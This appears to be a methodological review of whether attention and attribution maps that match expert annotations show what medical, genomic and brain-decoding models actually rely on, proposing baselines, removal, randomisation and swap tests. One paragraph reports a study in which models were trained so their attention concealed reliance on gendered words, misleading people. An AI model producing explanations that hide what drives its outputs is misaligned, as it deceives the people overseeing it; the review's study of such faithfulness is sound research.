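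The network's scores had a mean Dice index of 0.47 with the marks on the 12-lead ECG. When Dobiczek and colleagues summed the scores across the leads and mapped them onto the CineECG path, the index was 0.56. They conclude that the mapping helps locate abnormal features.

These figures are probably too high. For each kind of signal, Dobiczek and colleagues tried about 1,200 combinations of four attribution methods, three ways of processing the scores, and thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They chose the combination with the highest Dice index and reported its results on the same 20 recordings. They could have avoided this problem by choosing the combination on ten recordings and testing it on the other ten.

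They also gave no chance baseline, although two of the weaker attribution methods come close to providing one. The scores from these methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, had almost no rank correlation with the experts' marks. They still reached a Dice index of 0.46 on CineECG and 0.42 on the 12-lead ECG. This can happen because a map that marks everything does quite well. If the experts mark a fraction $p$ of the recording, a map that marks all of it has a Dice index of

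$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

or 0.46 when $p$ is 30%. The best method's lead over a nearly uninformative one was therefore only 0.10 on CineECG and 0.05 on the 12-lead ECG.

The overlap on CineECG was higher when the diagnoses differed (0.57) than when they agreed (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that the network can locate the abnormality even when its final classification is wrong, and that doctors could use the map to investigate errors. The result could also mean that the map has little to do with how the network reaches its answer. Twenty recordings are too few to decide between these explanations.

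### Medical images

*Is our attention misplaced?* (Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, 2026) compared two kinds of image classifier with radiologists' annotations. The classifiers were a vision transformer, whose tokens are image patches, and ResNet50, a convolutional network without attention. Both learned to separate healthy from diseased images, using chest X-rays in one experiment and mammograms in the other.

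Zhu and colleagues made the transformer's maps with attention rollout. They made ResNet50's maps by covering parts of the image with a grey square and recording how the output changed. They then split each map into marked and unmarked pixels at a cutoff of 0.5 and counted the pixels where it matched the radiologists' annotation.

| Images | Model | Classification accuracy | Agreement with radiologists |
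|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 | 70.40% | 88.07% |
| Chest X-rays | Vision transformer | 77.40% | 94.72% |
| Mammograms | ResNet50 | 90.26% | 94.85% |
| Mammograms | Vision transformer | 95.53% | 96.96% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the transformer's attention is "not misplaced". However, their measure, like plain accuracy, counts as agreement every pixel that both the map and the radiologist left unmarked, so a blank map would score very well.

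The published chest X-ray results suggest that a blank map could score very well. The figures imply that about two thirds of the test images were healthy, and these presumably had no marks. If the radiologists marked 10% of each diseased image, a blank map would match their marks on about 97% of all pixels, more than either model did. The marked areas may have been larger or smaller than that, but Zhu and colleagues could have checked by scoring a blank map.

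The transformer's higher agreement may therefore mean only that fewer of its pixels passed the cutoff. The two models also differed in their training and map extraction methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention. Calculating intersection over union only for diseased images would be a much better test.

### Single-cell models

Some of the most thorough controls come from biology. Single-cell models take the activity of thousands of genes in one cell as input and assign attention weights to pairs of genes. Researchers often read a high weight as a sign that one gene regulates the other. But the activity of two genes can also rise and fall together across cells, which biologists call co-expression, without either gene regulating the other.

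*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two single-cell models, scGPT and Geneformer. Attention weights in one of Geneformer's late layers matched TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links, with an area under the curve of 0.75 (0.5 is chance). Early layers better matched a database of interactions between proteins. From these initial results alone, a study could have reported that the model had learned gene regulation.

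Agreement with TRRUST can be misleading because a few genes in the database regulate a great many others. In a comparison on K562 cells, a widely used cell line, attention scored 0.66 against the database, while a shuffled network that kept each gene's number of links scored 0.63. Most of the agreement could therefore come from identifying well-connected genes rather than the specific genes they regulate.

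Kendiukhov's second reference was a set of experiments in which researchers turned down one gene at a time in K562 cells and recorded which other genes changed. For 280 of these experiments, Kendiukhov scored every other gene by its attention link to the turned-down gene, then tested whether the genes that changed had higher scores. For the main analysis, Kendiukhov used the layer that had done best on separate brain data, to avoid picking the layer that gave the best result on these experiments.

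Three simpler kinds of score went through the same test. One was the ordinary correlation between the two genes' activity. Another was the variance of the second gene's activity, which is the same whichever gene the researchers turned down. The third combined that variance with the gene's average activity and the share of cells in which it gave no reading. Kendiukhov later repeated the tests on RPE1 cells, from the retina:

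| Score | Area under the curve, K562 cells | Area under the curve, RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the second gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to the three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562 cells, attention did no better than a correlation that requires no neural network. Each gene's variance did far better than either, even though it doesn't indicate which gene the researchers turned down. Some genes change in many experiments, so a fixed ranking of genes can predict much of the outcome.

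Even with a low score, attention might add information by being right about the few genes that the simple statistics miss. Kendiukhov therefore tested whether adding attention improved a prediction based on the three statistics, and it did not. The test used about 560,000 pairs of genes, enough to detect a small improvement. More flexible models and harder splits of the data gave nearly the same result.

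Another control compared each changed gene with up to five unchanged genes that had a similar average, variance and share of missing readings. Attention scored lower, at 0.609 in K562 cells and 0.568 in RPE1 cells, and still added nothing to the three statistics. Kendiukhov also switched off the attention heads that best matched TRRUST, which did not significantly reduce performance.

When Kendiukhov removed the part of the attention scores that gene statistics could predict, the match with TRRUST in K562 cells fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three quarters of the signal above chance. But Kendiukhov writes in the paper's discussion that 97% of the TRRUST signal remained after this kind of adjustment. The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on this figure.

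The paper's title says that attention "captures co-expression", which is a little stronger than the results in the table support. Two scores can have the same area under the curve and still rank different genes highly. In RPE1 cells, attention also did clearly better than correlation. The safer conclusion is that attention added nothing to simple gene statistics in either cell type.

No known method reliably recovers regulatory links at this scale, so Kendiukhov also had no positive example to show that the tests would detect a model that had learned them. The experimental reference includes indirect effects, where one gene changes a second, which then changes a third. A model that had learned only the direct links would lose points for missing the indirect ones.

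### Scoring a simple statistic first

The same precaution would be useful in every field described here. Before researchers credit a model with expert knowledge, they should score a simple statistic against the same reference set. They should choose one that they can calculate without the model and that might match the expert's choices for reasons other than expert knowledge.

| Task | Simple statistic | Why it might match the reference |
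|---|---|---|
| Speech from implanted electrodes | Change in each channel's power when the patient speaks | Channels in speech areas respond to speaking |
| Imagined hand movements | Fall in mu and beta power at each electrode | The fall is usually largest over the motor cortex |
| ECG diagnosis | Size of the voltage at each point | The QRS complex is tall and also important for diagnosis |
| Chest X-rays | Average position of marked areas in the training images | Many abnormalities are in the lungs |
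| Gene regulation | Variance of each gene | Variable genes change in many experiments |

If the statistic scores as well as the model, the overlap can't show that the model has learned anything beyond the statistic. The model may still be using the right inputs, since a good ECG classifier should depend heavily on the QRS complex, and a ranking by voltage would agree with it.

Some findings would survive such a comparison. Bender and colleagues found that P waves count against atrial fibrillation, and the size of the voltage couldn't reproduce this result because it has no sign. The network must have learned something about the direction of the effect. Researchers can look for more such findings where the simple statistic and the expert disagree, such as on low ECG waves that matter for a diagnosis and tall artefacts that don't.

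### Pictures, overlap scores and controls

The studies differ in what they measured and in what they compared it with:

| Study | Measure | Main result | Comparisons made | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DBConformer* | Picture of attention weights | Higher weights on C3, Cz and C4 | Four datasets | Attention fits known physiology |
| Bender and colleagues | Average signed scores | P waves count against atrial fibrillation | Healthy people, second database, other attribution methods | Network learned textbook features |
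| Attia and colleagues | Variation in output explained by standard measurements | 49 to 70% | Linear and non-linear students | Network uses known features and new ones |
| Rajpura and Meena | Accuracy after retraining | 66.63% on model's channels, 70.85% on expert's | All 64 channels | Accuracy alone is not enough |
| Zhu and colleagues | Agreement over all pixels | 94.72% and 96.96% | Another type of model | Attention is not misplaced |
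| Dobiczek and colleagues | Dice index | 0.56 and 0.47 | Several attribution methods | Mapping to 3D improves localisation |
| Wang and colleagues | Jaccard index and accuracy after retraining | 0.53; 33.95% against 39.69% | All channels, two classifiers | Method is interpretable to some degree |
| Kendiukhov | Area under the curve | 0.704 for attention, 0.881 for variance | Correlation, gene statistics, matched genes | Attention adds no regulatory information |

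A picture of attention scores can show problems, such as high scores on noise. But it is weak evidence that the model agrees with experts, because there is no threshold that the model could fail to reach. The person who chooses the examples may also unintentionally pick ones that look right.

An overlap score is better than a picture because other people can compare it with another number. Without that other number, the score can be as misleading as a picture, and possibly more so, since 94.72% sounds precise. Retraining can also show that two lists with a high overlap are unequal in practice, as in EEGChaT's patient 11.

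Controls can completely change the conclusion. An area of 0.704 would look respectable on its own, but it looks poor compared with 0.881. The other models might well do better under similar tests. EEGChaT's overlap, for instance, is far above what random channels would give.

Most of the missing controls would take little work. A blank map for the X-rays or a fully marked ECG needs no new annotations or training. The experimental reference in Kendiukhov's study is harder to match, because nobody can switch off a patient's brain areas one at a time to see which ones speech depends on. For implanted electrodes, researchers will usually have to rely on an expert's list, so it is especially important to know how a simple statistic would score against it.

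## Testing whether the model depends on the inputs it attends to

The Jaccard index compares a reference list drawn up independently of the model with the module's top ten channels, which come from a step partway through the model. The model's output plays no part in the calculation. If someone replaced the classifier behind a trained EEGChaT module with one that always outputs the same word, no channel would affect the answer. The module would still compute the same weights, and its top ten channels would still have a mean Jaccard index of 0.53 with the reference list.

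In real models too, the method that agrees best with experts can be one of the less faithful. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* scored several ranking methods on both agreement and faithfulness, using hospital records. For agreement, it checked whether the top-ranked measurements were those that count as severe under SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. On one of the five models, a method called WinIT agreed best with SOFA, with an area under the curve of 0.611, compared with 0.549 for integrated gradients. But WinIT was among the less faithful methods on that model. Removing the inputs it ranked highly changed the predictions by only 0.030 on average, compared with 0.051 for integrated gradients.

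### Removing inputs

The simplest test of faithfulness is to remove inputs and see whether the prediction changes. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its chosen answer when it has the full input $x$. Let $x_{\setminus k}$ be the input without its $k$ highest-ranked parts, and $x_k$ the input with only those parts. Two measures are in common use:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_k)$$

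A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important inputs should hurt the prediction. It should have low sufficiency, because the important inputs should be nearly enough by themselves. (The name is confusing, since a *small* value means that the inputs suffice.)

Take an invented model with four channels, each worth 1 when present and 0 when removed. Channels A and B carry the same signal, and the model takes the larger of the two. It also uses C and ignores D:

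$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -1 + 2\max(A,B) + C$$

With all four channels, $z$ is 2 and $p$ is 0.88. The table shows the results for three possible top-two lists.

| Top two | $p$ without them | Comprehensiveness | $p$ with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| A and C | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| C and D | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

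Channels A and C together reproduce the full prediction exactly, yet their comprehensiveness is no better than that of C and D, even though D is useless. This happens because B replaces A when A is removed. Removing one channel at a time would be even more misleading, because removing A or B alone would have no effect and the model would appear to use only C. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that removal tests assume each input contributes independently of the others, an assumption that A and B violate.

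Fan and colleagues combine the two measures into a single score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). In the example, this gives 0.32 for A and B, 0.15 for A and C, and 0.09 for C and D. The combined score ranks A and B highest, but an engineer who could record from only two channels should choose A and C. It's safer to report the two measures separately, for several values of $k$.

Removing an input usually means replacing it, since most models expect a fixed number of inputs. If a researcher sets a channel to zero for three seconds, the speech decoder receives a recording unlike anything in its training data. The prediction may then get worse because the recording is strange, not because information is missing. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders* compares three options for hospital records: deleting a measurement, replacing it with the median from the training data, or replacing it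 with the same patient's nearest value in time. The paper prefers the last as the most realistic. However, a patient's potassium at nine o'clock is usually close to the value at eight, so this option keeps much of the information and may understate how much the model depends on the original measurement.

For implanted electrodes, a good replacement would be the same channel's signal from a recording of a different word. That signal looks normal by itself, though it may not be consistent with the signals from neighbouring channels. A fall in accuracy still wouldn't prove that the channel carries information about speech, because some inputs are useful only for cancelling noise in others.

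Researchers also need to compare the result with the effect of removing other inputs. They usually remove the lowest-ranked inputs, but this is a weak test. The model may make little use of dozens of the 110 channels, and a ranking passes if any ten of those are at the bottom. Removing ten random channels is a better control, and removing ten random channels from the same electrode is better still.

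### Altering the attention or the parameters

Researchers can also keep the inputs fixed and change the attention weights. They might set the largest weights to zero and rescale the rest, shuffle the weights among the inputs, or search for very different weights that give the same output. If the output barely changes, the original weights are a poor explanation of it, or at least not the only possible one.

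The earlier example with channels A, B and C shows how easily different weights can give the same output. Their values were 1, 4 and 10, and weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gave 2.545. Weights of 0.485, 0.515 and 0 give the same result, even though B now ranks first and C, which supplied more than a third of the original result, gets no weight. With hundreds of inputs there are far more such combinations, including many that the model would never produce.

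Changing an input's weight and removing the input can have different effects. In EEGChaT, a channel with a tiny weight can still determine the weights of the other channels. Setting its weight to zero after the module has computed the weights would hardly change the mixture, but replacing the channel's recording could change the mixture completely.

Other parts of the model can also compensate for a change, which Fan and colleagues call "self-repair". The softmax function is one cause, because it makes attention weights add up to one. Suppose three channels have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and values of 5, 5 and 1, for a result of 4.2. The first channel contributes 2.0 of this. If a researcher removes it and rescales the other weights, they become 0.67 and 0.33. The second channel's contribution rises from 2.0 to about 3.3, so the result falls only to 3.67.

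A different test is to train the model from scratch with every attention weight fixed at the same value. If accuracy doesn't fall, the task didn't require unequal weights. This tests the architecture and the task more than any one trained model, because the new model can adapt. For instance, it can learn to give irrelevant inputs very small values, which has the same effect as giving them small weights.

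The uniform test wouldn't work well for EEGChaT because equal weights would make all 16 mixtures identical, each the average of all channels. Accuracy would presumably collapse, but only because the classifier had lost nearly all of its input. A more informative test would let the module learn one set of weights per patient and use it for all of that patient's recordings. If accuracy didn't drop, the module wouldn't need to recompute its weights for each recording.

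Finally, researchers can replace the model's trained parameters with random ones and recompute the ranking. If the ranking stays much the same, it can't reflect what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). When they randomised the later layers of an image classifier, the saliency maps from one popular method hardly changed.

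Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since a ranking can change a great deal and still be wrong both times. A method can also fail because of the size of the input signal. For example, integrated gradients might still give the R waves of an ECG high scores in a random network because they are tall. For EEGChaT, the test would also provide a baseline. If the top ten channels from an untrained module already overlapped with the reference list, training could not account for all of the 0.53.

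### The dispute over attention as explanation

Most of these tests became popular through an argument among language-model researchers that began with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace mainly tested LSTMs with an attention layer on top, on tasks such as classifying film reviews, identifying diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

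Attention agreed only weakly with gradients. Their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged about 0.4 for sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 for messages about hockey or baseball. Attention's agreement with word removal, which tests one word at a time, was similarly low. Gradients and word removal mostly agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and found that the median change in the output was often small, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also used optimisation to find weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original attention was highest on "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was effectively the same.

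Two exceptions help explain the results. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.7 for the film-review sentences in a simpler model that processes each word separately and then takes a weighted average. Jain and Wallace suggest that the LSTM lowers the correlation because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's representation before the attention layer, much as the early layers of a transformer do. The other exception was notes from patients with diabetes, where changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

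In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero instead of shuffling them. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in many cases neither changed the classifier's decision. They then removed weights one by one until the decision changed, which generally took fewer removals when they ordered the weights by gradient than by size. A weight's size was therefore some guide to its effect, but its gradient was generally a better one.

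Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace later that year. They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text without changing the model that normally computes them. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, and it would be surprising if no alternative existed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

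"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first measured how much attention varies between random seeds, and the second fixed the attention at uniform during training. The third trained a new model, called an adversary, to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. The fourth used attention weights from one model to guide a much simpler one, which looks at each word without its context. If the weights reflect which words matter, the simple model should benefit from them.

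The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well a model identifies the positive cases on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform attention | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
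| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

With uniform attention, the LSTM scored 0.07 lower on diabetes but only 0.01 lower on film-review sentences. On two sets of news and discussion texts, which are not in the table, the difference was less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those two from the rest of the study, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The rule is sensible, and it also removes some of the evidence that Jain and Wallace had used.

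The simple model did much better with the LSTM's weights than with the adversary's on three tasks, so the adversary's weights were a worse guide to which words matter in those tasks. On the anaemia task, the scores were practically identical. The results show that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights don't rule out attention as an explanation, but they don't establish that attention is faithful.

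In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues trained models with a penalty for attending to chosen words, such as gendered words in a biography from which the model predicts the person's occupation. Attention to these words fell sharply, but accuracy hardly changed and the models still relied on them. People who saw the attention weights tended to believe that the model wasn't using gender. This shows that a low attention weight doesn't guarantee that a model ignores an input. It isn't evidence that ordinary attention is misleading, since speech decoders aren't trained to deceive.

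Later papers mostly changed the question. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would prefer attention to methods designed to produce them. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, considers the debate unlikely to end soon. Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion seems the most useful. They argue that every explanation simplifies, so no explanation method will be perfectly faithful, and that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input. On that view, the results above don't contradict each other. Attention was a better guide for averaging models than for LSTMs, and better for notes from patients with diabetes than for notes from patients without it.

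### Whether EEGChaT's evidence bears on the dispute

Wang and colleagues cite this dispute when they describe their results as empirical support for the claim that attention is not not explanation. Their main evidence, the overlap with the reference list, has no bearing on the dispute, which is about whether attention reflects what a model does. Neither side tried to settle it by checking whether attention picks the words a person would pick.

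Their retraining experiment is more relevant because, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a simple model, it checks whether weights from one model help another. EEGConformer did much better with EEGChaT's top ten channels than with all of them, so the weights contain information about which channels are useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter drew a similarly limited conclusion, that the weights encode some measure of importance that doesn't depend on the model.

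Some of the other accuracies help show whether the attention is needed. When EEGConformer had all the channels, adding EEGChaT improved its accuracy by 13 points. The gain may come from well-chosen weights, but a layer with fixed weights might have produced much of it. When Wang and colleagues gave Du-IN's network only ten channels, adding EEGChaT didn't help. Accuracy fell from 47.17% to 46.86% on EEGChaT's channels and from 53.51% to 50.44% on the reference channels. Attention over the channels seems to add little to a strong classifier when the channels have already been narrowed down.

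EEGChaT has one advantage over the models in the dispute, in that its weights directly multiply the signals the classifier receives. Jain and Wallace's results for LSTMs therefore don't automatically apply to it. But Wang and colleagues didn't remove inputs from the trained model, alter its weights or randomise its parameters, so they have no direct measurement of faithfulness.

The removal test would need no new training, only the existing models and each patient's 300 or so test recordings. A researcher would replace EEGChaT's top ten channels and record the fall in accuracy, then do the same with the ten reference channels. If replacing the reference channels lowered accuracy more, EEGChaT's ranking would have missed channels that the model uses. If it lowered accuracy less, the ranking would describe the model better than the reference list does, and their disagreement would not be evidence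 that the ranking is unfaithful.

### Recent tests on patient records

Fan and colleagues ran one of the broader recent comparisons, on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. They trained three models on three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Two of the models contain attention, so gradient-weighted attention could be tested on six combinations of model and task. It beat integrated gradients in four of the six, each of the other four methods in at least five, and a random ranking in all six.

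Gradient-weighted attention's lead over integrated gradients is uncertain. If the two methods were equally good, it would still win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time. The comparison with the random ranking is firmer, and it shows that even well-known methods can do worse than guessing on a particular model. DeepLIFT and LIME each lost to the random ranking in three of nine combinations, and GIM lost in two.

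Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is faithful "when leveraged properly", by which they mean combined with gradients. They didn't test attention without gradients, so the gradients may deserve most of the credit. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders* did test plain attention, on earlier and later versions of the same hospital's records. These are the average changes in prediction after removing the top-ranked inputs, for the four models with attention results:

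| Ranking | Discrete transformer | Same, with pretraining | HyMaTE | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

Plain attention was far better than a random ranking in three of the models and about twice as good in the fourth. It roughly matched integrated gradients in two models and was much worse in the other two. A clinician couldn't tell from an attention map which kind of model produced it, so someone has to run the test for each new model.

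*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its model forecasts a patient's next measurements from the most recent ones, with attention over the variables. On intensive-care records with 37 variables, Joshi and Hauskrecht masked the attention weights of the three most attended variables and rescaled the rest. This raised the mean squared error of the forecasts by 0.0417. Masking the three least attended variables changed it by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

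The model's design makes this plausible, because attention operates on each variable's own recent values before any layer has mixed the variables. The averaging models for which Jain and Wallace found the best agreement work in much the same way. Still, the contrast between the top and bottom variables is partly to be expected, because a variable with almost no weight contributes almost nothing, so masking that weight can't change much. Comparing the top variables with three random ones would be a harder test.

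The experiment also masks only the attention weights and leaves the inputs unchanged. CVTA forecasts each variable by adding corrections to its last recorded value, which reaches the output without passing through the attention. If potassium is masked, its forecast still starts from the patient's last potassium reading. The test shows that the attention weights affect the corrections, but it doesn't measure everything the model takes from a variable.

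### Recent tests on brain recordings

The results for brain recordings are less encouraging. In *SPD-MetaFormer Is What You Need for Small-Data Brain Decoding*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained two existing models for scalp recordings, MAtt and GBWAtt, with both their normal attention and uniform attention, using ten random seeds per participant. The tasks were to identify imagined movements, tell which of several flickering lights a person was looking at, and detect the brain's response to an error.

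Uniform attention changed the mean score by at most 0.36 points out of 100. The score was accuracy for the first two tasks and the area under the curve for the third. All six confidence intervals included zero, but the widest ran from about −1.2 to +1.2 points, so a small effect is still possible.

So little changed because both models, which divide a recording into only three or seven parts, had learned to weight those parts almost equally. Even in the least equal case, with three parts, the reported entropy (a measure of how evenly the weight is spread) implies typical weights of about 0.32 to 0.35. The formula for the attention scores limits the largest weight to $e$ (about 2.7) times the smallest. With three parts, one could still have a weight of 0.58, so the limit alone can't explain the near-equality. Forcing the attention to be sharper brought no consistent improvement.

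An attention map from such a model could easily look convincing. Plotting software usually stretches the colours to fit the data, so a weight of 0.35 would look bright and one of 0.32 dark. If the brightest part happened to match the textbook, a reader could not tell that the model was practically taking an average. Reporting the weights would prevent this. The finding may not extend to EEGChaT, which has to select from about 110 channels, most of them irrelevant to speech.

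*Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) introduces BrainCoDec, the clearest example of a model whose attention matches expert knowledge even though the matching inputs aren't essential. BrainCoDec uses functional MRI, which measures activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, to predict a list of numbers that describes the content of the picture a person is looking at.

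In the last of its eight layers, the model attended more to areas that respond to faces and bodies when people viewed faces, and more to three areas that respond to scenes when they viewed places. These attention maps closely resembled maps from separate scans that locate such areas in each person. Researchers checking only for overlap would normally stop here and report that the model had learned the organisation of the visual cortex.

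The researchers also removed the matching areas from the input. This hardly affected decoding for most of the four categories they tested (faces, places, food and words). Only removing the scene areas caused some loss. They conclude that the model doesn't rely on any single functional region.

Unnatural inputs can't explain why decoding stayed the same after a whole area was removed. BrainCoDec accepts any number of voxels and was trained on random selections of 200 to 4,000 of them, so missing voxels are normal for it. If removing a whole area did disrupt the model, decoding would get worse.

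Redundancy is a more likely explanation. Many parts of the visual cortex respond to the same picture, and the model decoded about as well from 4,000 voxels as from all of them. Training on random selections of voxels also favors a model that doesn't depend on any particular group. BrainCoDec may therefore use the face areas when it has them and other areas when it doesn't, like the invented model with channels A and B. In that case, the attention map could be faithful even though the removal test didn't show it.

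The attention might just follow whichever voxels are most active. The researchers chose face pictures by how strongly they activated the face areas, and then found high attention in those same areas. If attention only follows activity, a map of activity would match expert knowledge just as well. Also, by the last layer, the voxels' representations have exchanged information seven times, so a high weight on a voxel in the face area doesn't necessarily mean that the model is using the activity there.

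Removing more voxels would help separate these explanations. A researcher could remove the face areas, then the voxels that receive the most attention once those are gone, and so on until the decoding fails. If attention is faithful and the information is redundant, the decoding should fail much sooner than when the researcher removes voxels at random. Keeping only the face areas would also show whether they are sufficient for decoding, even if they aren't necessary.

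Swapping inputs is an even better test than removing them. Suppose a person is looking at a face, and the researcher replaces the activity in the face areas with activity recorded from the same areas while the person looked at a beach. If the model uses those areas when they are available, its answer should move towards the beach, even though the activity in the rest of the brain still corresponds to a face. A strange input might make the answer generally worse, but it wouldn't be expected to move the answer towards that particular beach.

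The same test would suit EEGChaT, where neighbouring channels may also carry similar signals. A researcher could take a recording of one word, replace the ten highest-ranked channels with the same channels from a recording of another word, and count how often the decoder outputs the second word. Repeating the swap with ten random channels from the same electrode would show how much of the effect depends on the ranking.

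## Why a model's useful inputs can differ from an expert's

A channel with no trace of speech in it can still help a speech decoder. A removal test might therefore show that the decoder depends on a channel no neurologist would list, and both the ranking and the neurologist could still be right. A decoder can also depend on a channel that a neurologist would list, but for a different reason, and then their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

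### Suppressor variables

Suppose a decoder has to tell two words apart, and the target is 1 for word A and −1 for word B. Channel 1 records the target plus noise from the patient's heartbeat. Channel 2, far from any speech area, records only that noise.

| Recording | Word | Target | Noise | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
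| 2 | A | 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | B | −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

Channel 2 takes the same values for both words, so it is useless by itself. Channel 1 is higher for word A on average, but its sign is wrong in recordings 2 and 3. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the target exactly. Channel 2 is a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

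A model that makes this subtraction depends on both channels. It gets recordings 2 and 3 wrong if a researcher sets channel 2 to zero, and recordings 1 and 4 wrong if channel 1 is set to zero instead. A faithful ranking must therefore rank channel 2 as important. An expert listing the channels that carry speech would leave it out, and the Jaccard index between the expert's list and a list of the channels the model uses would be 0.5, even though neither list contains a mistake.

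Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used an example like this to warn neuroscientists against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. In another of their examples, the suppressor (channel 2) gets twice the weight of the informative channel (channel 1). When channel 2 rises by 1, the noise in channel 1 falls by 2 on average, so adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 cancels as much noise as possible. The output's correlation with the target is 0.83 with channel 1 alone and 0.92 with both channels.

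The factor of two depends partly on the units. If both channels had the same spread, as they do after EEGChaT's rescaling, the suppressor's weight would be only 0.43 times that of the informative channel. That could still put the suppressor in the top ten if most of the other 100 channels are useless.

EEGChaT's attention weights are never negative, but its classifier can subtract one mixture from another, so a suppressor could still get a high weight. There may be less noise to cancel than in the example, because bipolar referencing removes any signal that reaches two neighbouring contacts equally. Some of the 20 white-matter channels on Du-IN's list could be suppressors, but nobody seems to have checked.

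It isn't clear how often suppressors rank highly in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) used resting-state recordings from one patient's implanted electrodes, with 38 usable channels. They added an artificial signal to some channels in about half of the recordings, then trained linear classifiers to detect it. Channels without the signal seldom ranked in the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and present in many channels.

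This is reassuring, but according to the same paper, typically only 2 to 20% of channels in real recordings respond selectively to a condition. That would be at most eight of the 38, so at least two channels in a top-ten list would lack the signal, unless the model gave no weight to channels without it.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction called the activation pattern. It replaces each channel's weight with the covariance between that channel and the model's output:

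$$a_j = \text{Cov}(x_j, \hat{y})$$

In the table above, the output equals the target, so the covariance is 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2. In the researchers' simulations of classification, activation patterns correlated with the true map of the signal at 0.96 to 0.99, and the weights at 0.44 to 0.76. The researchers also extracted five components of the alpha rhythm from real scalp recordings. The largest weights were always over the centre of the head, but the activation patterns placed three of the components at the back, where the visual areas are.

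### Whether an explanation should credit a suppressor

The activation pattern assigns no importance to channel 2, although the model depends on it. Some researchers think explanations should work this way. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They tested common explanation methods on artificial images whose relevant pixels they knew, and most of the methods could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors.

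Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then showed mathematically why this happens, using a model with two inputs. If the noise in the inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

If the noise is correlated, the suppressor has a nonzero weight and a nonzero score in a removal test. That score is $w_1^2c^2s_1^2$ when the researcher measures the rise in squared error. The suppressor's gradient is also nonzero, because gradients equal the weights in a linear model.

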